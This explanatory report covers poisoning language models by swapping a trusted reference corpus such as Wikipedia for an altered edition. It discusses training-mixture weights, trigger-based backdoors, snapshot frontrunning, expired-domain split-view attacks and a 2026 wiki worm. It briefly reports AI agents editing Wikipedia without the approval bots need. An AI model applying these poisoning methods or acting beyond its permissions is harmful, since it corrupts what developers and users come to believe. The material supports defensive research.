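# Data poisoning by replacing a whole trusted reference corpus

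## What it means to replace a whole reference corpus

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns an outsider who slips a small number of harmful documents into a very large collection. But a government, a publisher, a group of editors or an AI developer could also replace an entire trusted source, such as Wikipedia, with an altered version, and models could then learn from that version as though it were the original. Altered encyclopedias already exist, though their makers mostly intended them for human readers.

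### How a source enters a language model

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers run a passage through it, compare the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens (usually words or parts of words) with the token that actually came next, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pretraining, then use much smaller rounds of training to turn the model into an assistant. Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. A model gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is" because its training texts mostly continue that way. If most of them had "Sydney", the same procedure would produce a model that answers "Sydney".

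The training mixture is the set of sources the text comes from, with the share of tokens drawn from each. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its mixture unusually completely. Of 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, 76.1% came from web pages in the archive of the nonprofit Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from program code, 3.4% from mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

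A source's share of a training run need not match its share of the available text. The developers of Olmo 3 had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, 0.37% of the text available to them, and drew 152 billion tokens from those pages by going over them about four and a half times. Drawing on a source more often than its size would imply is called upweighting, and the source's resulting share of the run is its effective weight. If a source holds *n* tokens, the developer goes over it *r* times and the whole run is *T* tokens long, the effective weight is *rn*/*T*, which is 2.6% for the mathematical pages. The developers did not upweight Wikipedia and Wikibooks in this stage, using 2.51 billion of the 3.69 billion tokens they had.

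Developers nevertheless value some sources for reasons other than size. A reference corpus is a body of text, such as an encyclopedia, that developers treat as reliable and include in training as a named source. Wikipedia is the leading example. It is in nearly every open training corpus, according to *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, a page from Wikimedia Enterprise, the service that supplies Wikipedia's data in bulk. The processing described in *Olmo 3* reflects this trust. Web pages go through blocklists, rules against spam and repetition, three rounds of deduplication and a quality classifier, while the only steps described for Wikipedia are removing markup and removing pages with 25 words or fewer. An altered encyclopedia substituted for Wikipedia would have to pass only those two steps.

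Developers also work from snapshots, which are dated copies of a changing source, rather than from the live site. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its pages and instead publishes complete copies, which for the English edition appear on the 1st and 20th of each month. Snapshots can stay in use for a long time. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, was trained on a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, which contains none of the corrections editors made after that date. A provenance record, which lists where data came from, when it was taken and who changed it, would help a developer trace an alteration. But most corpus creators flatten the download into plain text, as Wikimedia Enterprise observes, and so lose the author and date of each article's latest revision.

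### Sparse poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In sparse poisoning, the adversary adds or alters a small number of documents so that a model learns a chosen behaviour. This is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare string. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally without it.

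Many AI systems look up documents in an external library while they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can corrupt this library as well as the training data. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes poisoned training data, which affects the parameters a model learns, from a poisoned library, which can affect answers without any retraining. Restoring the library stops the system from retrieving the false text, but a model that learned from an altered encyclopedia keeps what it learned until someone trains it again.

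### Corpus substitution

Corpus substitution means replacing all or most of a reference corpus with an altered version that keeps its name, place or role in the training data. A doctored snapshot still labeled "Wikipedia" keeps the name, a different file at the address the training software reads from keeps the place, and another encyclopedia that a developer uses in place of Wikipedia keeps the role. A version counts as altered only if its claims differ, through changes or omissions; new wording or a new layout is not enough. "All or most" refers to how much of the source is replaced, not how much of its text differs, so a replacement edition can leave nine in ten articles exactly as they were.

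Replacing a whole corpus differs from sparse poisoning most obviously in the amount of text involved. The 250 documents planted by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. English Wikipedia had about 7.3 million articles in November 2026. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center summary by Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), puts its length at over 5 billion words, which is between 6 and 7 billion tokens at the usual ratio. The cleaned text available for Olmo 3 was shorter, at 3.69 billion tokens. Even at that length, a substituted Wikipedia would hold almost 9,000 times as much text as the 250 documents, and altering only 1% of it would produce nearly 90 times as much poisoned text. These ratios do not measure the strength of an attack. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, stresses that success depended on the number of poisoned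 documents, not their share of the data, and adds that nobody yet knows whether this holds for more complex behaviours.

Sparse poisoning also differs in that it usually relies on a trigger, which hides the planted behaviour from people who test the model in ordinary ways. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't counteract what the model learns to do when it appears. An altered encyclopedia needs no trigger, because its account of a war or a border is relevant to any question about that war or border. Some sparse poisoning works without triggers too. For example, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, shifted models' preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, by mixing in one-sided questions and answers that made up at most 0.1% of training tokens.

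Replacing a whole corpus also lets an attacker make the changed texts agree with one another. Planted documents agree on the claim they introduce, but the articles around them stay the same. If an attacker changes the birthplace in a biography, the article on the real birthplace and the biographies of the subject's siblings still have the old fact. An attacker who controls the whole edition can change all of these articles to match, although a hasty rewrite by many people could be full of contradictions.

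Sparse poisoning also leaves nearly all the original articles in the source, where they can contradict the planted ones, while substitution removes them. The original account may survive elsewhere in the mixture, in books or on websites that copied it. This makes a cross-source check possible, in which one source's claims are compared with those of other sources to find alterations. But routine cleaning can remove some of these surviving copies. *Olmo 3* describes a step that groups near-identical web pages and keeps only the most recently crawled page in each group. If a website republishes an altered article that differs from the original in two sentences, and the crawler reaches that page last, this step would keep the altered copy and delete the original.

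Finally, the two attacks require different access. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker has little money or skill and can tamper with only a small number of pages, and that everyone who maintains or downloads the data is honest. Such an attacker can edit Wikipedia but cannot keep control of its content, because volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. Replacing the whole corpus requires lasting control of the publisher, the snapshot, the copy that developers download or the developer's own files, or legal power over someone who has that control. This is far harder for an outsider than planting 250 documents, but an employee with write access to the training data may only need to change one file.

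### Hard cases

Suppose a rival edition copies 90% of an encyclopedia and rewrites its articles on selected topics. Training on this edition instead of the original counts as corpus substitution, but adding it beside the original does not, because the training data still contains the original articles in full. Substitution counts even when the altered share is small, since a small share of a large encyclopedia can be many articles. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ruwiki, an edition made to conform to Russian law, had changed the text of just under 1% of the articles compared. The same rate in English Wikipedia would mean about 70,000 rewritten articles.

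Slow capture by an encyclopedia's own editors is harder to classify because the replacement doesn't happen on any single day. But developers train on snapshots, and a snapshot taken after the capture could match a rival edition word for word. Two identical files have the same effect on a model, so if the rival edition counts as a replacement, the captured one must too. Not every changed snapshot can count, however. English Wikipedia receives an edit about every six seconds, so every snapshot differs from the one before, and one with 250 vandalised pages is also a new file under the old name. The distinction depends on how much of the coverage of a subject has changed. If other pages still give the original account, the case is sparse poisoning, but if only the new account is left, the snapshot is a substitute for the old one, at least on that subject. Even then, the definition is least precise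 here, because someone has to judge whether the editors bent their standards or simply learned something new, and the text alone may not settle it.

A censored edition with missing pages counts as a replacement if it takes the full edition's place. The missing pages leave a gap rather than false statements, and what a model learns about the subject will come from its other sources. The size of the gap depends on how thorough the censor is. If the article on a massacre disappears but the event remains in the history of the city and the biographies of the officers, much of the original account survives. Blocking a site can lead to a more complete replacement. China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since April 2019, as Seets and colleagues note, while a similar site, Baidu Baike, remains available. A developer there who uses Baidu Baike for encyclopedic text has replaced the whole source,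 because Baidu Baike serves the same role even though it is a separate work, not an edited copy.

Adding new web text, however much, does not replace a reference corpus if the original stays intact. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text an attacker could get into training data by posting comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In a simulation, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of pages, which the researchers compared with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. The 0.13% figure assumes the attacker posts wherever comments are possible. The test comments also averaged under 40 words, so comparing by number of documents overstates how much text the attacker adds. Still, the pages with comments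 could outnumber Wikipedia's articles. They would not remove Wikipedia from the training mixture or reduce the number of times a developer repeats it, and all the original articles would remain to contradict the comments.

The last case is a developer that rewrites its own training data. This counts as replacement when the rewriting changes the claims in a reference corpus and the new text takes the place of the old. Stripping out markup and paraphrasing faithfully do not count. Some developers use language models to paraphrase training text into a cleaner form, and Graf and colleagues tested whether planted material survives this process. Nonsensical strings disappeared, as did about a third of the planted claims about companies. Genuine facts in an encyclopedia may well survive more often than odd claims in a comment, but if they were lost at a similar rate, a rewrite meant only to tidy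 the text would produce an altered version. A developer can also openly swap one collection for another, as Olmo 3's developers did when they replaced their earlier set of mathematical web pages with a newer one. That is an ordinary change of source, because nobody altered the claims of a reference work.

### Effect and intent

NIST's definition of poisoning requires an adversary, but corpus substitution does not. Each of the verdicts above depends on which text ends up in the training mixture, regardless of intent. Ruwiki's editors set out to satisfy Russian law, a block on Wikipedia restricts what people can read, and a developer that paraphrases its data is usually trying to improve it. All three can change a model without anyone planning to distort it. People can also decide to use text for training after it has been written. Ruwiki's founder has announced that he intends its data for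 training language models, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues, so articles that editors rewrote for the public may become training data without further changes.

Source influence is the change in a model's outputs that results from removing or replacing one source. The cleanest way to measure it is to train two models that differ only in that source and compare their answers. The same swap would have the same influence whether a spy, a censor or a careless engineer made it, and that influence could be close to zero. A hostile replacement of a source that supplies 0.04% of tokens might have little effect if the same facts appear many times elsewhere in the training data, while a well-meant rewrite of a heavily upweighted source might have a large one. Intent matters more for defence, because an attacker who knows that a developer compares editions will try to make alterations that the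 comparison misses, whereas an editor who works under a published law has little reason to hide the changes.

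## Training-mixture records: how much weight reference sources carry

How much a substituted encyclopedia can influence a model depends partly on how much of the model's training text comes from it. Some developers publish tables of their training mixtures. In the largest open runs, Wikipedia's direct share has shrunk to a fraction of a percent, but text generated from Wikipedia can now make up a larger share than Wikipedia itself.

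### Effective weight, worked for GPT-3

In the formula for effective weight, *rn*/*T*, the number of passes (*r*) can matter as much as the size of the source (*n*) or the length of the run (*T*). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists 499 billion tokens of text available for training OpenAI's GPT-3, of which English Wikipedia supplied 3 billion, or 0.6%. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, going over Wikipedia about 3.4 times and the much larger Common Crawl portion only 0.44 times. Wikipedia's effective weight was therefore 3.4 × 3 / 300, or 3.4% (the paper's table, which uses rounded figures, gives 3%). Dividing by the 499 billion tokens available, instead of the 300 billion used, would wrongly give 2%. A sentence from Wikipedia turned up in training nearly eight times as often as a sentence from Common Crawl.

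Earlier models relied on Wikipedia even more. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes early models such as Google's BERT (2018) as trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Wikipedia supplied about 2.5 billion of BERT's 3.3 billion training words. The Pile, an open collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, included English Wikipedia three times, so that it made up 1.5% of the total bytes. Meta's LLaMA (2023) was trained on about two and a half passes over Wikipedia in 20 languages, or 4.5% of its 1.4 trillion training tokens.

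Training runs have since grown much faster than Wikipedia. For Wikipedia to make up 3% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, the developers would have had to train on it 48 times. They avoid repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because the returns diminish rapidly after that. Seven passes would have given Wikipedia an effective weight of only 0.44%.

### Openly documented mixtures of 2025 and 2026

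The reference corpus makes up 0.04% of tokens in both Olmo 3's final training mixture and Dolma 3, the pool it was drawn from. Graf and colleagues cite its share of documents in the pool, which is higher, at 0.067%, because the average article has about 550 tokens, compared with 930 for the average document. The share of documents rises to 0.11% in the final mixture because the developers discarded many web pages, but the share of tokens barely changes.

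*Olmo 3* also explains how the developers chose the proportions. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, measured how well each one predicted the right answers to benchmark questions, and used the results to estimate the best mixture for the full run. The resulting mixture depended on whether the benchmarks emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, so a team that cares most about factual recall might give encyclopedias more weight than this one did.

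*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. For the first and longest training phase, the paper lists five passes over 10 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, or 50 billion of 23.05 trillion tokens (0.2%). That phase stopped after about 20 trillion tokens, so the actual number of passes was closer to four, but Wikipedia's share was the same. *UltraBERT* (2026), on a successor to BERT, reports a Wikipedia share of 0.5%. The highest recent figure is 6.0%, for a set of small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), whose training included less than one full pass over Wikipedia.

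| Training run | Wikipedia tokens available | Passes | Tokens in the run | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 billion | 3.4 | 300 billion | 3% |
| LLaMA (2023) | about 26 billion, in 20 languages | 2.45 | 1.4 trillion | 4.5% |
| *Olmo 3*, pretraining | 3.69 billion, with Wikibooks | 0.68 | 5.93 trillion | 0.04% |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 3.62 billion | 0.2 to 0.8 | 12 to 50 billion | 6.0% |
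| Soofi S, first phase | 10 billion, English only | 5 (planned) | 23.05 trillion (planned) | 0.2% |
| *UltraBERT* | 3.9 billion | 2.33 | 2 trillion | 0.5% |

The counts of available text are only roughly comparable, because developers extract and tokenize Wikipedia differently. Still, its effective weight varies more than a hundredfold among the recent runs, and much of the difference comes from the length of the run. Results from a small model trained on a Wikipedia-rich mixture may therefore overstate how much the same substitution would affect a large model.

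A source that makes up a small share of the whole training run can make up a much larger share of the text in one language. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, point out that for many small languages Wikipedia is among the few public sources of text, so few other sources would contradict a replaced edition. Some of these editions also receive more trust than they deserve. When Tatariya and colleagues ran filters normally reserved for web pages over every non-English Wikipedia, they removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters, mostly near-identical pages in editions that bots had largely written. Models trained on the remaining text generally did as well or better, so part of Wikipedia's measured weight was repetition that added little to training.

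### Later stages of training

Many developers follow the main pretraining run with a shorter stage of richer data. The Olmo 3 team considers small, valuable sources better suited to this stage, which it calls midtraining. Its midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens has no plain Wikipedia text, but it includes 3.0 billion tokens of questions and answers that another language model, Qwen2.5, generated from Wikipedia passages. That is 3% of the stage, about 70 times Wikipedia's share of the main run. Across both stages, 5.5 billion of roughly 6 trillion tokens come from Wikipedia directly or indirectly, and more than half of those 5.5 billion are generated text.

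Text used late in training may also affect the model more. The same developers focused on midtraining when removing leaked test questions, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. If so, effective weight would understate the importance of late text, because it counts every token equally regardless of when it appears in training.

Practice differs between developers, however. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes three phases, with the second and third using mainly high-quality datasets such as Wikipedia. The Soofi S developers instead tended to make only one more pass over sources they had already repeated, and the combined share of academic and encyclopedic text fell from 8.0% in the first phase to 6.4% in the second. A single percentage for the whole run would not show these differences between phases.

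### Copies on the web and quality-aware upsampling

Olmo 3's developers repeat some text heavily, but they select it page by page, using a method they call quality-aware upsampling. After removing duplicates, they sorted web pages into 24 topics, scored each page with a quality classifier, and divided each topic into 20 tiers by score. They then fitted a curve for each topic that sets how many times each tier appears in the mixture, from zero for the worst pages to at most seven for the best. The curve's average is the topic's average number of passes, which follows from the topic's chosen share of the mixture and the length of the training run. In their published example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. If the topic averages one pass, that top 5% supplies 35% of its training tokens.

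This method applies only to web pages, so Wikipedia's own file gets no benefit from it, but a website's copy of a Wikipedia article might. If the copy reaches the top tier, it is included seven times, about ten times the official file's average of 0.68 passes. It is uncertain whether encyclopedia prose scores that highly, because the classifier's examples of good text were instructions, chatbot conversations and forum answers that explain things simply, not reference works.

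Deduplication keeps copies of a page from adding up. Removing exact duplicates cut the web collection from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. Another step collapsed near-identical pages, and a later one removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each. A hundred mirrors of an article could therefore shrink to one page, which the upsampling step might then multiply. The developers describe these steps only for web pages, so the official article and one web copy can both survive. The mixture tables for Olmo 3 and Soofi S have no separate row for encyclopedia text inside web pages, so its total weight is unknown.

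### Text generated from encyclopedias

Niklaus and colleagues say that training on text rewritten by language models is now standard practice, and cite one project that rephrased two trillion tokens of web text. Encyclopedias are an obvious source of text to rewrite. Soofi S trained on SYNTH, a dataset that the company Pleias and the AI Alliance generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. The English part of SYNTH supplies 120 billion tokens over two passes, which is 0.5% of the first training phase and more than twice the weight of English Wikipedia.

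The concentration on a few articles matters more than the total. Spread evenly across the 58,698 articles behind it, SYNTH's English text comes to about 2 million training tokens per article, compared with about 7,000 for an average English Wikipedia article after five passes. Someone who altered those pages before Pleias generated the dataset could have affected hundreds of times more training text per page than Wikipedia's own weight would suggest. Much of the generated text may be explanation rather than the article's own claims, so the multiple for any one fact would be smaller.

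Some training text described as "Wikipedia" style comes from other sources and adds nothing to the encyclopedia's weight. In one of their tests of rewriting prompts, Niklaus and colleagues had a model paraphrase ordinary web pages in Wikipedia's formal English. The resulting text has an encyclopedia's style but the web pages' claims, so altering Wikipedia would not change it. Small models trained with this text averaged 13.1 points across a set of benchmarks, compared with 14.6 for questions and answers made from the same kind of page and 13.8 for a leading collection of unrewritten pages. Results like these give developers a reason to turn reference works into questions and answers, as the Olmo 3 team did.

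### Yandex's rewrites of online encyclopedias

The most direct comparison of rewriting with plain repetition comes from the Russian technology company Yandex, which released a new base model for its Alice AI assistant in November 2026. Its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes an experiment with encyclopedia pages that the developers knew contained the answers to an internal test. Models trained on repeated copies of the pages scored 59.5%. Rewrites alone raised the score by 2.3 points, and questions and answers alone by only 0.1. Originals, questions and rewrites together raised it by 6.9 points. Since the source pages were the same, the gain came from varied presentation rather than new facts. The gain is probably larger than a developer could expect in ordinary use, where most pages do not answer a test question.

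The rewrites place one fact in many settings. In Yandex's illustration, a statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 becomes a guide's speech to tourists on a riverboat, a passage in the style of an old chronicle, and a question with its answer. If the source had given the wrong year, a faithful rewriter would have repeated the error in all three. A search for duplicates would probably not connect the three versions, because their wording differs.

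Yandex first used the method at scale for a model it introduced in October 2025, which it built by training Alibaba's Qwen3 on several trillion more tokens. Augmented text made up about 5–10% of that additional training, far more than the direct share of Wikipedia in any of the large recent runs above. Yandex concentrated on the sources it found most useful, particularly Russian-language online encyclopedias and a factual database built for search. In a short experiment, a model trained on the augmented data scored about 6 points higher on a harder factual test than one trained on an older Yandex corpus.

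The benefit did not carry over easily to the new model, which Yandex trained from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens before its later stages. Longer runs did not show the expected gains, and some scored lower than shorter runs. The developers attributed this to dilution, because each useful fact now made up a smaller part of the mixture. Extra passes over the same data did not solve the problem. They then extended augmentation to about 30% of their collection of factual web pages, which raised the score by about 3 points in a short run. A longer run gained about 5 points, but it also included all the other improvements to the data, so the result does not isolate the contribution of encyclopedias.

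The developers do not say which encyclopedias they used. An early version of their test drew only on Wikipedia, but the training text may have come from elsewhere. The omission matters in Russian because Ruwiki is an alternative edition whose articles on some subjects differ from Wikipedia's. Readers of the report cannot tell whether the rewrites were based on one edition, both or neither.

### Quality filters modelled on reference works

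An encyclopedia can also affect training without supplying any tokens. Learned quality filters often keep web pages that resemble a trusted reference corpus, which Tatariya and colleagues note is typically Wikipedia. One kind of filter is a classifier trained to tell encyclopedia articles from random web pages. Another is a small language model trained on the encyclopedia, which gives a page a better score the more predictable its wording is to the model. For LLaMA, Meta instead trained a classifier to separate pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and discarded pages that did not resemble the cited ones.

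Such a filter relies mainly on vocabulary and style, so a replacement edition with altered dates or birthplaces should affect it little. An edition that dropped a whole subject could make web pages on that subject look less like reference text. With LLaMA's method, an edition that cited different publishers would also change the examples of good pages, and some of those publishers' errors might enter the mixture. These predictions are based on how the filters work, and the mixture records contain no tests of them. They also do not apply to every developer, since Olmo 3's classifier did not use Wikipedia as its standard.

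### What a replacement would reach

Replacing only the official Wikipedia file would leave much of the original text in the training data. Olmo 3's web pages come from 104 Common Crawl collections ending in December 2024, which would still contain copies or quotations of the original articles. A developer who replaced Wikipedia today but kept using SYNTH, a synthetic dataset from 2025, would also train on a large amount of text generated from the earlier articles.

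The same persistence would preserve altered claims if the replacement happened before the datasets were generated. Anyone who generated questions or rewrites from an altered edition would copy its claims into a separate dataset, which other developers could reuse without downloading the encyclopedia. Restoring the original encyclopedia would not correct that dataset. The consequences of a substitution therefore depend on its timing as well as the source's direct weight, and a developer would need to know which snapshot each generated dataset came from.

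Surviving copies may not reach the model either. Yandex's developers searched the web for pages that helped answer their factual benchmark questions, then checked whether their own corpus included them. They had never collected 41% of the pages, and their filters had discarded another 24%, which left 35% in the final corpus. A famous date will probably survive such losses because so many pages give it, but an obscure one may appear in the encyclopedia and almost nowhere else in the training data. Even a source with a tiny effective weight may be the main source for such facts, although they may appear too rarely for a model to learn them.

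### What developers leave out

These calculations are possible only for models with unusually full documentation. Droste and colleagues observe that most open models come with little more than a total token count. Closed laboratories can disclose even less. OpenAI published GPT-3's mixture table in 2020, but in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) it withheld details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

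Without a mixture table, outsiders cannot tell how many tokens a reference source contributed, how many passes were made over it, or how long the training run was. To judge the effect of replacing a reference corpus, they would also need the edition and date of each corpus, a list of the datasets generated from it, and the examples used to train the quality filters. Even the fuller records have gaps. The first training phase of Soofi S includes 1.35 trillion tokens of specialised synthetic data from NVIDIA, 5.9% of that phase, and part of this data consists of Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content. The mixture table has only one row for the whole dataset, so the size of that part is unknown, and it could be many times the direct weight of Wikipedia.

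## Feasibility studies and incidents: how a whole source could change hands

An altered encyclopedia can affect a model only if it gets into the training data. Researchers have estimated that an outsider with little money could alter only a small fraction of a source. The people who could replace all of it are mostly insiders, governments and the encyclopedia's own editors, and we know about them from incidents rather than experiments.

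### What an outsider could alter

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the resulting damage. In a paper released in 2023 and formally published in 2024, Carlini and colleagues examined whether an attacker could make such changes. They found two weaknesses in how people distribute large datasets.

The first affects datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, a common format for image collections because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images separately and gets whatever the owner of each address is serving that day. Anyone can register a domain name after it expires, so the owner may have changed since someone compiled the list. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different content at the same address. They calculated that $60 a year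 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

Even 0.01% is enough for some attacks. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, trained a model on it, and got the model to misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also registered some of the expired domains and, in six months, logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the collections for signs that anyone had done this before and found none.

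But expired domains hosted only 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, so an attacker who bought all of them would control less than 2% of either collection. Wikipedia's text is less exposed to this weakness because developers download it as a finished file.

The second weakness does affect Wikipedia. Its snapshots follow a public schedule, and the software copies the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. If an article contains a false edit when the software copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

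The researchers estimated the attack's potential without editing Wikipedia, since vandalising it for research would have been unethical. They used past snapshots to test how well an outsider could predict when the software would copy a given article, and most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. They also used 18 months of edit history to measure how long unwanted edits survive, and found that about 32% of the edits volunteers reversed had lasted more than an hour.

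A false edit fails if it arrives after the article is copied or if someone reverses it before then. For each article, the chance of success is (1 − *L*)(1 − *R*), where *L* is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise, and *R* is the probability that a volunteer reverses it in time. The researchers did not know the exact copying times, so they used whichever end of each possible range was worse for the attacker. With the best choice of timing, the average chance of success across all articles was 6.5%.

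This figure is the success rate of a single attempt on each article, so an attacker who wanted to alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia would have to edit every article. At the current size, that means making 7.3 million edits in about a day to get roughly 475,000 false articles into the snapshot. Limits on editing speed and blocks on offending addresses would stop the attack long before it finished, and the researchers doubt that anyone could reach the full percentage. Their estimate also excludes the defences they propose, such as holding a snapshot back until volunteers have reviewed recent changes.

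Frontrunning is better suited to sparse poisoning of a few chosen articles, where an attacker could try repeatedly. The poisoning would be temporary, because the next snapshot would contain the corrected text.

Of the 35 other language editions the researchers examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one. The share of articles exposed ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Even at the highest rate, about three-quarters of the articles would be unaffected.

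AI agents could do much of the editing, though they would face the same account limits. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit its pages without the approval that bots need. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's warning that agents might "make misleading edits at scale".

### The Wikimedia incident of 5 March 2026

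People with special permissions can change far more than an ordinary editor, as a Foundation employee accidentally showed on 5 March 2026. The employee was reviewing user scripts, small programs that editors write to customise the site, and loaded a large batch of them from an account with extensive permissions. One was malicious, and it copied itself into other users' scripts and acted with their permissions. According to *The wikis are currently read-only*, a discussion on the Foundation's public bug tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, vandals had used the script against two other Russian-language wikis in 2023. A user had placed it on Russian Wikipedia in 2024, where it had been inactive until the employee loaded it.

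In a statement that Parkinsond reproduces in *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages*, the Foundation said the code ran for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki. It closed all its wikis to editing for about two hours and had restored the affected pages by the time it issued the statement later that day. It believed there was no permanent damage and had no reason to think Wikipedia was under attack.

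Press reports often say that the script changed about 4,000 pages. As VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki* reports, that number is an estimate by the security news site BleepingComputer (3,996 pages, plus the scripts of about 85 users), and the Foundation's statement gives no count.

Accounts also differ on which pages the script hit. SC Media's *Wikimedia Foundation hit by JavaScript worm; editing restricted* describes damage to several wikis, including Wikipedia. The Foundation names only Meta-Wiki, and a bug tracker contributor who had read the code wrote that other wikis were unaffected. The Foundation's version is more likely to be right, and the script's origin on Russian Wikipedia may explain some of the confusion. Meta-Wiki, where volunteers coordinate their projects, contains policies, proposals and discussions but no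 encyclopedia articles, so the incident probably changed little or nothing that a developer would download as Wikipedia.

There is no sign that the changes reached a snapshot either. The Foundation's statement doesn't mention snapshots. If English Wikipedia still took them on the 1st and 20th of each month, as it did in 2022, 5 March fell between two of them.

Recovery was simple because the script could act only through the ordinary editing interface, which records every change and lets others undo it. The cleanup did not require rolling back the database, and no edits were lost, according to the issue of Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper that opens with Smallbones's interview *Bernadette Meehan, new Wikimedia Foundation CEO* (2026). But one of the newspaper's writers argued that a malicious person with the same access could have caused a global catastrophe.

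The script's speed would have been an obstacle to replacing a whole corpus. If BleepingComputer's count is right, it changed about 174 pages a minute, and at that rate it would have needed 29 days to reach every article in English Wikipedia. It was also easy to notice because it posted "closing the project" in Russian on page after page. A less conspicuous script could have run for longer, but its many edits would still have appeared in the public edit log.

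### Five routes to a whole source

To replace an entire encyclopedia, an attacker needs lasting control at one of at least five points between its editors and the model.

| What someone controls | Who holds the power | How much text it reaches | How long the change lasts | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy developers download | Whoever maintains a prepared dataset or mirror | The whole file, for everyone who downloads it afterwards | Until someone compares it with the original; earlier downloads stay altered | No well-known case for an encyclopedia |
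| The host or publisher | The site's owner, privileged staff, or an intruder | Every article, possibly including its edit history | Days if staff notice an intruder; indefinitely if the owner is responsible | Yes, at a web archive; no well-known case at Wikipedia |
| The editing community | A dominant group of administrators | One language edition, mainly the subjects the group cares about | Years | Yes, at Croatian Wikipedia |
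| The law | A government with power over the publisher | The subjects the law covers | As long as the government enforces the law | Yes, in state-approved encyclopedias; Wikipedia has faced pressure |
| The developer's own data | The developer's managers and data team | The whole source, in that developer's models | Until the developer retrains on other text | Developers often change sources; no well-known swap of Wikipedia for an altered edition |

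#### The copy developers download

Many developers use a prepared version of Wikipedia instead of processing the official snapshot themselves. One such version, Wiki-40B, covers about 40 languages, and Carlini and colleagues say it is often used to train multilingual models. Whoever maintains such a file could change all of it at once. Their study assumes that maintainers are honest, so it does not consider this possibility.

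A substitution here could be hard to notice because the live encyclopedia would be unchanged, so the volunteers who catch vandalism would have nothing to revert. Comparing the file with an official snapshot of the same date could reveal the changes, but developers may not do this. Two of the image datasets in the study came with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. The researchers looked at the six most popular download programs for each dataset, and only one in six checked the fingerprints.

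#### The host or publisher

An intruder who took over Wikipedia's servers could go further than the March script, because direct access to the database might allow changes that never appear in the public edit history. The Foundation faced that risk in October 2026, when developers of PHP, the programming language behind Wikipedia's software, disclosed two critical flaws. These could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in, according to 阿利恩 (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, an IT company's summary of official notices and press reports. The Foundation took several systems offline as a precaution. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports that the maintenance ended at 12:30 a.m. UTC on 22 October. There were no reported changes to any article.

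An intruder who managed to break in would still struggle to keep an altered Wikipedia in place. Readers and editors would notice changes to familiar articles, and the Foundation could restore the text from older snapshots on other people's computers.

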